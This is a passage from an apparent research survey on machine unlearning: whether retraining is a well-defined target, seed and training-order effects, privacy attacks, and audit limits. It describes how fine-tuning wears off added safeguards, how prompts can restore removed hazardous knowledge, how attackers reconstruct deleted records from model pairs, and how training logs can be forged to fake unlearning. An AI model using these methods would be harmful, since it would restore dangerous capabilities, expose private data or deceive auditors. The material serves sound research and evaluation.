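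For comparison with filtering, they applied circuit breakers, one of the methods that did badly on the airplane images, to the unfiltered model. They then fine-tuned this model and the filtered ones on encyclopaedia articles unrelated to biology. The filtered models' scores did not change, while the effect of the circuit breakers quickly wore off. If we use the filtered models in place of a retrained one, nearly all of this recovery is excess. The articles did not contain the recovered knowledge, so it must already have been in the weights.

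O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on biology papers. Enough of this training can teach the subject to any model, so they measured how much it took. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as the models with safeguards added afterward. They note that this is still not much training in absolute terms.

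Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, obtained a similar result for medicine, which they used as a harmless substitute. Their models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights. They filtered individual tokens as well as whole documents, since a few medical sentences can appear in texts on other subjects. They found filtering about ten times as robust to further fine-tuning as RMU. The effect of filtering also grew with the size of the model. An unfiltered model needed only a seven-thousandth of the computation to predict medical text as well as their largest token-filtered model, compared with about a thirtieth when they filtered whole documents.

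Slow relearning doesn't prove that the knowledge is missing. *DETER* (2026) describes models trained to suppress a subject during pretraining, in addition to having it filtered from their data. They needed more than twice as much fine-tuning to learn the subject as models that had only the filtering. This extra resistance departs from the retraining standard, because a retrained model would learn the subject at the normal speed.

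Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, make the same point with the models from *Deep Ignorance*. They rewrote the unfiltered model with different weights that give exactly the same outputs, so nothing was removed. After brief fine-tuning, the rewritten model got 42.7% of held-out questions right, compared with 60.0% for the unfiltered model with its original weights and 45.3% for the filtered model. A rewriting of the filtered model made it learn almost as fast as the unfiltered one. These results come from three runs of 293 steps, so they don't show whether the filtered model's advantage would also disappear over 10,000 steps.

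They also show that a model can contain no information about the right answers and still learn them in one training step. Suppose the input is either 1 or −1, the right answer equals the input, and the model multiplies the input by a weight a. When a is 0, the output is always 0 and reveals nothing about the right answer. A single training step can set a to 1, which makes every answer correct. One rule covers both cases, so training on one input also corrects the answer for the other. Independent facts have no such rule, which is why testing on held-out facts can reveal stored information when the speed of relearning can't.

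Filtering out a subject also differs from deleting a given forget set. The keyword list came from 24,453 documents on potentially dangerous biology, but the strict filter removed about one document in twelve from the whole training set, which would be more than 8 million in a collection of 100 million. If the forget set were one paper on flu viruses, a retrained model would still have trained on all the other papers about flu. It would know far more about flu than a filtered model and would probably learn the rest faster. Using the filtered model as the control would therefore exaggerate the excess recovery of a model that had unlearned that one paper. A filter can also miss documents in the forget set, for example because they use none of the listed words, and the filtered model would then have trained on data that a retrained model must not use.

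## Does "a model never trained on this data" name one definite model?

When O'Brien and colleagues filtered biology documents out of their training data, they repeated some of the remaining text so that every model trained on the same number of tokens. They could instead have stopped training sooner, which would have produced a different model that had also never trained on those documents. The retraining standard depends on what a model would have been like without the forget set, and that has no definite answer until we say what else would have stayed the same.

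### What to hold fixed

A developer who retrains has at least six choices to make:

- *Random seed.* The developer can reuse the original seed or draw a new one. Reusing it doesn't keep everything else the same, because shuffling a shorter list with the same seed usually puts the remaining examples in a different order.
- *Data order.* The developer can skip the forgotten examples and leave the others in their original order, or shuffle again. As the one-weight model from the first section showed, order alone can change the result.
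- *Number of steps.* If a tenth of the data goes, ten passes over the rest take a tenth fewer steps. Keeping the number of steps the same means about eleven passes, so the model may memorise the retained examples more strongly.
- *Replacement.* The developer can leave a gap, repeat retained examples or find new ones. A company that couldn't use one novel might have licensed another.
- *Settings.* Developers usually choose the learning rate and other settings by trying several on the full data. Cadet, Borovykh and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Unlearn*, trained their original and retrained models with the same settings, but a developer who had never had the forget set might have chosen others.
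- *Later stages.* Developers often collect more training data in response to the first model, for example by asking people to rate its answers. Retraining could reuse the old ratings, which the forget set may have influenced, or collect new ones for the retrained model's answers.

Philosophers have met the same difficulty with counterfactuals in general. David Lewis held in *Counterfactuals* (1973) that "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true when B holds in the possible worlds where A happens and which are otherwise most like ours. Suppose that in one world the model is trained without the data for the same number of steps, in another it is trained without the data for the same number of passes, and both worlds are equally like ours. If the model answers a certain question correctly in only one of them, then neither "it would have answered correctly" nor "it would not have answered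 correctly" is true.

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) explains causal claims through interventions, which set one variable from outside and affect the outcome only through that variable. Removing documents before the first training run is such an intervention, and it could change people's later ratings. Keeping the old ratings would take a further intervention, so retraining with the old ratings and retraining with new ones are different experiments and may have different results.

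The seed and shuffle order are random, but the developer makes the other choices deliberately. Even with those choices fixed, retraining can produce a distribution of models, so "the model would not have known Maria's phone number" becomes a claim about how often a retrained model knows it. Retraining many times measures the random variation, but it can't settle whether to reuse the old ratings. Two testers who decide that differently could each retrain a thousand times and still get different distributions.

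### One retrained model is one sample

Suppose retrained models get 60% of the forgotten images right on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points, and an unlearned model gets 63%. The unlearned model would look 6 points too accurate if compared with a retrained model that happened to score 57%, but it would match one that scored 63%. A tester who retrains only once can't tell whether that model's score is typical or estimate the standard deviation.

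So a gap smaller than retraining noise is no evidence that a particular model differs from a retrained one. On single facts, for example, Yang and Yeung's retrained models often differed from one another by up to 0.93 nats. Averages over many models can detect smaller differences. If 100 unlearned models averaged 63% and 100 retrained models averaged 60%, with a standard error of 0.3 points on each average, the two distributions would clearly differ, even though many of the unlearned models could have scores typical of retrained ones.

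The unlearned model is also one sample, because its behaviour depends on the seed of the original model and, if the unlearning method is random, on a second seed used during unlearning. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning* that evaluations commonly vary only the unlearning seed. To measure both effects, they trained 75 ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their seeds, then ran each unlearning method ten times on every network.

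In one test, the networks sorted the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 broader groups and had to forget one of the 100. The table shows how much accuracy on test images of the forgotten class typically varied, in percentage points. The figures are square roots of the average variances that Lanyon and colleagues report. UNSIR fine-tunes the model on artificial noise that stands in for the forgotten class.

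| Method | Spread due to the original model's seed | Spread due to the unlearning seed |
|---|---|---|
| Selective synaptic dampening | 17.2 | 0 |
| UNSIR | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Bad teacher | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| Random labels | 2.7 | 6.6 |

Repeating the unlearning on one original model can't reduce the spread due to that model's seed. With I original models and J unlearning runs on each, the variance of the average score is

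(T + U/J) / I,

where T is the variance due to the original model's seed and U is the variance due to the unlearning seed. For UNSIR, ten runs on one original model leave a standard deviation of 5.9 points, and unlimited runs would still leave 5.7. One run on each of ten original models, which also makes ten runs, leaves 2.4.

Lanyon and colleagues measure how much scores vary but not how often that variation changes the ranking of methods, which we can estimate. Suppose two methods differ by 5 points on average and both vary as much as UNSIR. If researchers run each method ten times on a single original model, they will rank them in the wrong order about 27% of the time. With one run on each of ten original models, this falls to about 7%. The estimate assumes independent errors that follow a bell curve, and reversals may be rarer if both methods start from the same original models.

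The 17-point figure for dampening may be too high. Lanyon and colleagues corrected an error in the published code, which had averaged gradients before squaring them. But they kept the old settings, which may no longer suit the method.

They also ran a small test on TOFU with five copies of a one-billion-weight Llama model, each trained with a different seed. After gradient ascent, the copies' scores for forgetting and general performance covered nearly the full possible range. Part of this spread may come from the measure, because forget quality on 40 questions can change a lot when one answer changes. But each copy took only about ten minutes to train, so there is little reason to test on just one.

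In the image experiments, retrained models typically varied less than models produced by unlearning from different original models. The unlearned models' extra variation is itself a failure to match retraining. A method can be right on average and still produce models far too accurate on the forgotten class in some runs and far too inaccurate in others. If researchers test it on only one original model, it may appear to match retraining perfectly by luck.

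Rankings of unlearning methods also depend on the datasets and networks used to test them. Cadet and colleagues compared 18 methods on nine combinations of dataset and network, using ten original models with different seeds for each combination. Two of the most consistent methods had come second and fifth in the 2023 unlearning competition, while the winning entry was less reliable on other datasets and networks. Triantafillou and colleagues had found that the competition's leading places were stable when they varied the scoring procedure, but they did not vary the task.

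### Two starting points and one target

Developers usually train language models in stages. They might first teach a model to follow instructions, then add specialist knowledge, and then teach it to refuse dangerous requests. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) argue that the order of these stages can make it impossible for "local" unlearning methods to match retraining. Local methods, such as gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO, use only gradients computed on the forget set.

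In the one-weight model, the weight ends at 4.5 if the 9 comes between the 2 and the 4, and at 5.75 if the 9 comes last, but retraining without the 9 gives 2.5 in both cases. Suppose we use gradient ascent to forget the 9, with a step size that makes the weight's distance from 9 grow by 10% at each step. After four steps, the weight that started at 4.5 is at 2.41, close to the retrained answer, but the one that started at 5.75 is only at 4.24. The second weight needs about seven steps, but by then the first has fallen to 0.23, so no fixed number of steps works well for both.

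Yu and colleagues prove a general version for linear models with many weights. One model trains on dataset A and then on B, and the other trains on B and then on A. Each stage minimises the squared error plus a penalty for moving away from the weights that the previous stage produced. Both models then go through the same gradient ascent on the same forget set. Let d(t) be the average squared difference between their predictions on m test points after t steps. With probability one, once t is large enough,

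d(t) ≥ (σ²g² / 4m)(1 + ρ)^(2t).

Here g is the size of the initial difference between the models' weights, counting only the directions that the forget examples span. The number σ measures how strongly differences in those directions must affect the test predictions. The growth rate ρ is positive and depends on the step size and the forget examples. The theorem assumes that the data come from continuous distributions, that no forget example is a combination of the others, and that there are at least as many test points as forget examples.

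The proof follows the difference between the two sets of weights. This difference starts above zero because each stage partly overwrites the one before, so the order affects where training ends. A step of gradient ascent then pushes each model's predictions away from the labels in the forget set. Both models have the same labels, which cancel out when we subtract one model's update from the other's. What remains is that each step multiplies the difference in weights by

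I + (2η/k)XᵀX,

where η is the step size and X is a table of the features of the k forget examples. I is the identity matrix, which by itself would leave the difference unchanged. The other term is positive in the directions that the forget examples span and zero in every other direction. The difference therefore grows by a constant factor per step in each of a few directions and stays the same elsewhere. After enough steps, the growing part dominates the difference in predictions.

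Suppose two models' predictions differ by 0.01, and the difference grows by a factor of 1.1 at each of 50 steps. It ends at 0.01 × 1.1^50, or about 1.17. If a prediction counts as matching when it is within 0.1 of the retrained model's, two matching predictions can differ by at most 0.2. The difference passes 0.2 at step 32, so from then on at least one of the two models fails to match.

The argument doesn't rule out a match for both before step 32. Long gradient ascent can also easily make any model miss the target, whatever its history. After 50 steps, the weight that started at 4.5 would be about −519. The theorem is therefore strongest for runs that developers would avoid anyway. Yu and colleagues recognise this and ran experiments partly to see whether models diverge within the first few steps.

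The proof does not assume that the initial difference comes from the order of the stages, so a difference due to random seeds would grow in the same way if it had a component in the directions of the forget examples. Yu and colleagues repeated one experiment with four seeds and found that, for each ordering, the results were close together at first but spread out as unlearning continued. Gradient ascent may therefore amplify the kind of variation that Lanyon and colleagues measured.

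### Four orderings of the same training

Yu and colleagues used five base models from the Llama and Qwen families, with about 1 billion to 14 billion weights. They fine-tuned each model on instruction following, TOFU's fictional authors, school maths problems and refusals of unsafe requests. They made four versions of each model, placing the refusals first, second, third or last and keeping the other stages in the same order. They then used each of the three local methods to make every version unlearn the refusals, with one pass over the data, which produced 60 unlearned models.

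The table shows the results for NPO. Each figure is the fall in the average log probability of 21 ways of refusing, such as "I'm unable to assist". A fall of 1 means that refusals became about 2.7 times less likely, and a negative figure means that they became more likely.

| Position of the refusals | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Llama 13B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.93 | 2.18 | 0.47 | 1.76 | 0.12 |
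| Second | 0.66 | 2.21 | 0.33 | 4.00 | 1.02 |
| Third | 1.22 | 3.45 | 0.62 | 3.07 | 2.31 |
| Last | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.64 | −0.86 |

In 13 of the 15 combinations of five models and three unlearning methods, the model forgot the refusals most slowly when it had learned them last. Both exceptions were Qwen models unlearned with SimNPO, though Yu and colleagues mention only one of them. The one-weight model similarly took seven steps to forget the 9 when it came last and four when it came earlier.

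*Form and Function* (2026) seems to find the opposite, calling unlearning "easier" for more recent data. But it measures how far the weights and the optimiser's memory of recent steps are from what they would have been without the deleted data, whereas Yu and colleagues measure how fast an answer becomes less likely. A model can lower the probability of an answer slowly and still be close to its retrained counterpart, or lower it quickly and overshoot.

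Damage to other abilities also depended on the order. Yu and colleagues report that the loss of accuracy on maths problems differed by more than 20 percentage points between orderings. Before unlearning, some versions of the smaller Llama models gave nearly identical predictions on both the forgotten and the retained prompts, but they diverged afterwards. A developer could not have predicted the divergence from the models' answers alone.

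Changing the order of training can even reverse the ranking of unlearning methods. When Qwen 1.5B had learned the refusals first, gradient ascent reduced them most, followed by NPO and then SimNPO. When it had learned them last, SimNPO reduced them most and gradient ascent least. Princeton Language and Intelligence, in its summary of *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, calls it unfair to compare methods without accounting for training order.

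In a smaller experiment, a Llama model with three billion weights learned three responses to each of 40 unsafe prompts. One was a refusal, and the other two were differently worded openings that agreed to help. Yu and colleagues trained the model in all six possible orders, then used gradient ascent to remove one of the two helpful wordings. In the two orders where the model had learned that wording first, both helpful wordings became less likely than the refusal. In the other four, only the targeted wording became less likely. This result from one base model and 40 prompts may not generalize, but it shows that training order can affect whether forgetting extends to a paraphrase.

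Most of these results come from a single run because of the computation required. Four repetitions with Qwen 1.5B and tests at other learning rates make it unlikely that chance explains the whole pattern, but the exact figures for the larger models are less certain.

### Is there something wrong with the target?

Yu and colleagues conclude that matching a retrained model is an "ill-posed target" for local methods when training has stages. Their definition of the retrained model mentions only the retained data, so it does not specify the order of the stages. One possible reply is that each model should have its own target, a model retrained through the same stages in the same order without the forget set.

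In the main experiment, however, this makes no difference. The other three stages always came in the same order, and each stage began with a fresh optimiser, so removing the refusals leaves the same training sequence in all four versions: instructions, fictional authors, maths. Apart from retraining noise, the four models have the same target even if we judge each by its own history. If their behaviour differs by much more than that noise, they can't all match that target.

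This also means the target was well defined. Yu and colleagues could have trained a model on the three remaining stages, but they compared the unlearned models only with each other. Their results show that these models diverge, but not which was closest to a retrained model or how far the others were from it. Fine-tuning a model through all four stages took about two hours on four GPUs for the smallest models and a day for the largest, so a few retraining runs for each base model would have answered both questions with modest compute.

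Separate targets do matter when the retained stages come in different orders. Suppose the forget set is part of dataset A. One model's target trains on the rest of A and then on B, while the other's trains on them in the reverse order. The theorem doesn't directly rule out each model matching its own target. But the difference between the two targets is fixed, while gradient ascent keeps increasing the difference between the unlearned models. After enough steps, at least one unlearned model must miss its own target too. Whether both can match after a few steps is still open.

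A developer who knows a model's history could use it to choose when to stop gradient ascent. In the one-weight example, the developer would stop after four steps for one model and seven for the other. In a model with many weights, stopping at the right time may not be enough, because later training can spread the forget set's influence into directions that gradient ascent on the forget set never changes.

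The theorem does not cover methods that train on the retain set, and these can have the opposite effect. In the earlier line-fitting example, each step of training on the retained points halved the distance to the retrained answer, whatever the starting slope. Two models with different histories would therefore move closer together. Deep networks have no such guarantee, but noisy fine-tuning can hide the remaining difference. The theorem also does not cover methods that prepare for deletion during training, such as SISA with its saved weights. Yu and colleagues reply that methods using retained data are hard to scale, because they tend to need more of it as the data gets more complex.

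The order of deletions can affect the final model, as can the order of training. *When Is Deletion Ordering Tractable?* (2026) starts from one trained model and varies the order of the deletion requests. Retraining after all the deletions gives the same distribution whatever their order, provided that the requests don't depend on earlier models. An approximate method whose final result depends on the order can't match retraining for every order.

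Local methods, which receive only the trained model and the forget set, have a further problem that doesn't depend on stages or on chance. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) shows that for some learning procedures, no such method can both match retraining closely and keep the model useful, because different datasets can give the same trained model but require different retrained ones.

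For example, a simple classifier might store only the smallest positive example in its training data. Trained on positive examples at 3, 5 and 9, it stores 3, and trained on 3, 8 and 9, it also stores 3. If the owner of the 3 asks for its deletion, retraining would give 5 in the first case and 8 in the second. Retraining gives a definite answer in each case, but the stored 3 and the deletion request aren't enough to determine which answer is right.

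The developer can solve this by keeping the retained data or by storing more information in the model. Radić and colleagues calculate how much more information this kind of classifier would have to store. For 1,000 examples chosen from a million possible positions, ordinary training stores about 10 bits of information about the dataset. Handling any request to delete up to 100 examples requires about 1,000 bits, ignoring constant factors. A developer who wants to honour deletion requests without keeping the training data may therefore have to release a model that contains more information about that data.

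## Does a retrained model forget what people want forgotten?

If a developer can list every document in the forget set and retrains the model without them, the retrained model meets the standard by definition, and nothing it does is due to those documents. But it may still produce the information that the person who asked for the deletion wanted removed.

### Other documents contain the same facts

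Suppose forty websites report that a mayor resigned over unpaid taxes, and one of them, a newspaper, asks a developer to delete its article from the training data. A model retrained without that article still learns from the other 39, so it can answer questions about the resignation about as well as before. The newspaper has what it asked for, because its article played no part in the new model. But if the mayor had made the request so that people could no longer learn about the taxes from the model, deleting that one article would have achieved almost nothing.

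Deleting all forty reports might not be enough either. A profile of the next mayor might mention that the post became vacant in March, and a tax office might announce that it had recovered money from a senior local politician. A model could combine the two, much as the retrained model in Fazel and colleagues' knowledge graphs could infer many of the deleted facts.

Bogen and colleagues distinguish removal from suppression and argue that neither guarantees the other. Suppression may even require a developer to keep the unwanted information. A filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to recognise Spiderman, so the developer would probably train it on such pictures. They also point out that a model retrained without a certain phone number could still produce it, because the model has learned what phone numbers look like from other examples.

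The phone number is a weak example, because a model guessing seven random digits will be right about once in ten million attempts. The Mickey Mouse example is stronger. CommonCanvas is an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, which permit reuse. Its training set contains no unlicensed copies of copyrighted Mickey Mouse pictures, but it includes personal photos from places like Disney World. When a user asks for "Mickey Mouse", the model can draw something that resembles him.

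A developer could add such photos to the forget set, but would then have to decide where to stop. If the developer removed only copyrighted pictures of Spiderman, photos of people in Spiderman costumes would stay in the training data. Also removing comic books, spiders and anything red and blue would delete a lot that nobody objected to. The retraining standard applies only after somebody has chosen the forget set, so it can't be used to decide what belongs in it.

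### Putting the knowledge back through the prompt

Language models can often do a task they have never trained on if the prompt explains it, an ability called in-context learning. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that, because of this ability, even exact unlearning can't control what a capable model will do. In their example, a model has forgotten what a tiger is but still knows about cats, size and stripes. If a user writes that a tiger is a big, striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again. The developer could also remove the model's knowledge of stripes, but the model needs that knowledge to reason about zebras.

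Shumailov and colleagues give a more serious example, in which a developer removes every use of the word "bomb" but leaves the model's knowledge of chemistry intact. A user can describe the explosive by its properties instead of naming it, and the model may infer the rest. An approximate method that matched retraining perfectly would have the same weakness. The researchers conclude that developers also need to filter prompts and answers, but expect such filters to be imperfect.

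The argument is strongest when the missing knowledge is short and easy to supply. It takes a few words to define a tiger, but a dangerous procedure may need pages of detail that the user doesn't have, in which case removing the knowledge from the model still makes misuse harder. Bogen and colleagues describe two ways the model could help anyway. A user who has found a recipe elsewhere might ask the model to explain the difficult steps, or might need only one harmless-looking fact to complete the recipe.

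Shumailov and colleagues illustrate their argument but don't measure how well it holds in practice. O'Brien and colleagues provided some evidence in 2025, when they found that models they had trained on filtered data could still use the missing biology if the prompt contained it. A model with a search tool might therefore be able to look up the biology without the user supplying it.

Feng and colleagues criticise tests that supply information in the prompt, but such tests may be realistic if they are meant to measure what people can do with the model.

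Shumailov and colleagues leave privacy out of their argument, but Bogen and colleagues describe a similar problem with privacy. Suppose a woman has her medical records deleted, and someone gives the retrained model her age and address. The model has learned from the records of similar people, so it may correctly infer that she has a certain illness.

### Comparing the old model with the new one

Retraining can also expose the deleted data to someone who has both the original and retrained models. The more accurately the developer removes a record's influence, the more directly the difference between the two models reflects that record.

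Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, tested this by training models on 5,000 records each and then retraining them from scratch without one record. The attacker sees how confident the original and retrained models are about a record and must decide whether it was deleted or was never in the training data. The attacker learns to tell the difference by training and retraining similar models on other data. The table gives the attack's AUC (random guessing scores 0.5).

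| Type of model | Dataset | Original model only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Adult | 0.497 | 0.882 |
| Logistic regression | Insta-NY | 0.490 | 0.983 |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.630 | 0.881 |
| Small image network | MNIST | 0.496 | 0.511 |

The decision tree revealed almost nothing about who was in its training data until somebody asked for a deletion. For the network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), having the models from both before and after a deletion hardly helped to identify whose data was deleted, so the risk depends heavily on the model and the data. Just learning that someone was in the training data can be harmful, for example if the model was trained on data from patients with a particular disease.

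In simple models, an attacker can go further and reconstruct the deleted record. Suppose we fit a line by least squares to the points (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (3, 12), which gives y = 1 + 3x. The owner of the third point has it deleted, and retraining on the other two gives y = 0. An attacker who sees both lines knows that the intercept changed by 1 and the slope by 3. Suppose the attacker also knows that the original data had 3 points, that their x values added up to 3, and that the squares of those values added up to 11. The attacker can then calculate

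3 × 1 + 3 × 3 = 12

3 × 1 + 11 × 3 = 36.

The first result is the deleted point's height above the new line, and the second is that height times the point's x value. So x is 36/12 = 3 and y is 12, which are the exact coordinates of the deleted point.

*Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Bertran, Tang and colleagues, 2024) applies the same relationship to linear regression with many features. The attacker doesn't know the totals for the training data, but can estimate them from public data of the same kind. The attack recovered deleted records almost perfectly after full retraining. Bertran and colleagues also attacked simple image classifiers and reconstructed recognisable versions of deleted CIFAR-10 images.

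In language models, the attacker can compare how likely each model thinks the next word is. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, favour words that the original model found more likely than the retrained one. With one of their settings, each word's score is

(probability in the original model)² / (probability in the retrained model).

Suppose the original model gives one word a probability of 40% and another 50%, while the retrained model gives them 10% and 60%. The second word is more likely under both models, but the attack's formula scores the first word 1.6 and the second about 0.42, so the attack selects the first. It excludes words that are extremely unlikely under the original model, since the formula could otherwise give them high scores.

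Wu and colleagues tested this on models they had fine-tuned on MUSE's texts. They retrained by repeating the fine-tuning without the forget set. The attacker knew the first half of each deleted text and tried to reproduce the rest word for word. The table shows how often the attacker succeeded.

| Language model | Retrained model only | Original model only | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 0.4% | 10.1% | 22.4% |
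| Llama-2 7B | 1.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |

The retrained model revealed very little by itself. Much of the risk came from the original model, which the attacker could have exploited without any deletion request. Having the retrained model as well added about 12 percentage points for Phi-1.5 and 5 for Llama-2.

*TRACE* (2026) describes an attack that doesn't require the beginning of the deleted text. After retraining, it reconstructed 5% of deleted news sentences exactly. After NPO, it reconstructed 27.5% when the attacker could see only the models' output probabilities, and 51.25% when the attacker had the weights. NPO changes the model specifically to make the deleted text less likely, which leaves a clearer trace than retraining.

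The retraining test was small, with a model of about one billion weights and deletions in batches of eight. The main experiments used ten batches, and if this one did too, the 5% is only four of 80 sentences. *TRACE* gives no result for the original model alone in this test, so we can't tell how many of those sentences retraining helped to expose.

Hayes and colleagues found that unlearning can also make retained records easier to identify as training data. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports the same effect for an attack that compares a model's predictions before and after unlearning.

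Matching retraining exactly offers no protection here, because the standard compares the new model only with a retrained one, not with the original. Differential privacy helps because it limits how much any one record could have changed the original model. Chen and colleagues found that it was effective against their attack, as was publishing only the predicted label without the confidence scores. A company can also withdraw the old model from its own servers, but it can't recall any copies people have downloaded or answers they have saved.

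### Forgetting more than retraining would

Some methods make a model perform worse on questions about the forgotten subject than a retrained model would. For example, a retrained model might get 60% of a set of four-option questions about dangerous biology right, because many answers can be inferred from ordinary textbooks in its training data, while an unlearned model gets 25%, the same as guessing. By the retraining standard, the unlearned model's score is 35 points too low, but a developer who wants to prevent people from using the model to make weapons would prefer the unlearned one.

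Researchers disagree about whether to call this unlearning. Yoon, Jun and No would use the word only when the result is close to retraining. With a reference model, developers can tell when to stop. Forgetting too much can damage related knowledge, as shown by the errors Dolgova and Stich found on images of couches. If lower scores always counted as better, a method could look good by making a model useless.

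Others would set the goal according to the developer's purpose. Liu distinguishes between withdrawing access to data, which may require proof, and correcting a model, where good test results may be enough to make the method useful. He also questions how useful retraining is as a guide for language models, since we often don't know how a retrained model would behave. If a model had never learned that Joe Biden was a politician, it might say that it didn't know who he was, or it might confidently make something up. Retraining the model would show which it does, but hardly anyone can afford to do that.

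Shumailov and colleagues use retraining as the reference only for privacy. For content regulation, they define unlearning as removing whatever knowledge helps the model produce forbidden content, regardless of which documents it came from. Much of the dispute is therefore about which definition the word "unlearning" should have. Researchers on both sides could agree that the biology model does not match the retrained model and may still be safer to release.

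Even for hazardous knowledge, the lowest score isn't always the best. A model without the knowledge would score about 25% on four-option questions. One that scores 5% must somehow recognise the right answers in order to avoid them, so someone could find those answers by checking which option it avoids. Shumailov and colleagues point out that a malicious user can similarly learn from refusals which recipes are worth looking for.

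### What retraining offers for each purpose

For someone who has withdrawn consent, retraining does what they asked, but the developer has to decide which data belong to that person. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, a request to delete someone's photos might cover only portraits, or also family photos and pictures of strangers with that person in the background. If the person wants to keep an illness secret, retraining may not be enough, and the developer would also have to suppress answers that reveal it.

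Exact retraining gives a copyright owner a model that has not trained on the listed copies of the work. The model should no longer reproduce long passages unless other copies remain in the training data, but it may still produce something very similar. Removal can also prevent uses that copyright law allows, such as parody.

A developer accused of copying a work might retrain the model without it and show that the model still produces a similar picture, to argue that the work wasn't the cause. Bogen and colleagues reject this argument because the remaining training data may contain other copies of the work or pictures derived from it. They are also wary of an artist arguing the opposite by showing that the retrained model produces a different picture, because retraining noise alone could explain the difference.

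When the aim is to correct a model, retraining works well against bad data that the developer can find. For instance, it removes the effect of an attacker's poisoned examples if the forget set includes all of them. Removing outdated facts, however, doesn't teach the model the current ones. If the developer removes all reports about a city's old mayor, they also have to add information about the new one before retraining.

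Retraining is least suited to reducing hazards. A developer can leave material with a high potential for harm out of the training data, and Bogen and colleagues give the molecular structure of the smallpox virus as an example. But they note that a model could derive formulas for toxic molecules from high-school chemistry, which few developers would want to remove. Users can also supply the missing knowledge in a prompt. A company can add filters to a model it runs itself, but anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filters.

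## What can an unlearning claim certify, and to whom?

A person who asks a developer to delete their data rarely sees the training run. The developer tells them "we have unlearned your data", perhaps with some evidence, and that statement could mean any of at least five things. The table lists these meanings roughly by the strength of the guarantee about the model.

| Claim | What would support it |
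|---|---|
| The developer ran a stated procedure | Training records that someone else can check, or a cryptographic proof |
| The procedure's output distribution is close to that of retraining | A mathematical proof, plus evidence that the developer ran the procedure it covers |
| The model matched retrained models on listed tests | Results for the unlearned model and for several retrained ones |
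| It still matched them after further training | Excess recovery near zero for each kind of training tried |
| The information is absent from the weights | An argument covering every way of getting it out, since tests can only refute the claim |

Running a procedure correctly doesn't guarantee that it works. Amnesiac unlearning subtracts the deleted record's own updates. A developer could do this without a mistake and still end up with a model far from the retrained one, as in the one-weight example.

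A proof of closeness with small ε and δ establishes much more. If its reference is ordinary retraining, it covers every test and any further training. But it doesn't show that the information is gone, because other documents may contain it, as with the mayor's resignation, or other people's deletion requests may reveal it, as in the example from Chourasia and Shah.

An unlearning test result may not hold after further training. In the airplane experiment, some classifiers matched a retrained model's accuracy on the forgotten images only until light fine-tuning. The bad teacher method's results on TinyImageNet showed that a model can withstand one kind of further training but not another.

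Even the last claim doesn't imply the others. An untrained network contains no information about any deleted record, but it would fail almost any comparison with a retrained model.

### The same weights from different data

In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue that an auditor can check only whether the developer ran a stated procedure. They imagine a developer who keeps the original model but wants to convince an auditor that the model was retrained without certain records. The developer has all the data and every intermediate version of the model.

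Different datasets can produce the same weights. Suppose a model has one weight, and each training step moves it halfway towards the average of a small batch of numbers. The batches {1, 9} and {4, 6} both average 5, so they move the weight to the same place. If the owner of the 9 asks for its deletion, the developer can leave the model unchanged and say that it trained on 4 and 6. The weight is the same either way, so inspecting it can't show which batch the model trained on.

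An auditor could ask for a training log as well. In a scheme called proof of learning, the log records the weights, data batch and settings at each step. The auditor repeats the steps and accepts the log if each result is within a small tolerance of the recorded weights. Some tolerance is usually necessary because different hardware rounds numbers differently.

Researchers designed these logs to expose people who had stolen a finished model. A thief without the training history would have to invent all of it, but a developer pretending to unlearn already has a genuine history and needs to change only the steps that used the deleted record.

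Thudi and colleagues call this forging. For each of those steps, they sample many batches from the remaining data and pick the one whose weight update is closest to the original batch's. The new log has the same weights as the old one but doesn't include the deleted record.

This works because each step uses the average over a batch, and averages over large batches differ little from one another. If b is the number of examples in a batch and σ² is the total variance of a single example's update, the chance that a batch's update is at least h away from the expected update is at most

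σ² / (bh²).

With σ² = 1 and h = 0.1, the limit is 10% for batches of 1,000 and 1% for batches of 10,000. Two random batches of 10,000 would therefore produce updates within 0.2 of each other at least 98% of the time. Thudi and colleagues prove that a developer who can choose the batch size and keep collecting data can get within any tolerance above zero. In their experiments with batches of 1,000 on a small network for handwritten digits, the replacement steps ended about 0.000001 from the recorded weights.

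"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that neither a model's final weights nor a log of its weights during training can define unlearning. It argues that the only claim a developer can support in an audit is that they used a particular algorithm designed to allow outside scrutiny.

### How exact must the match be?

In *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Baluta, Nikolic and colleagues (2023) reply that these substitutions are not exact. They give conditions that an auditor can check efficiently on a recorded training step. If the conditions hold, no other set of training samples could have produced exactly the same weights at that step. The conditions held at every step the researchers sampled, including steps that count as forgeable under the earlier method.

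Both results can be true because Thudi and colleagues allow a small error and Baluta and colleagues allow none. An exact match was easy in the one-weight example because only one average had to agree. In a network with 60,000 weights, the replacement batch has to produce the same change in all of them at once. Baluta and colleagues also found that small errors grow during training and produce clearly different final models.

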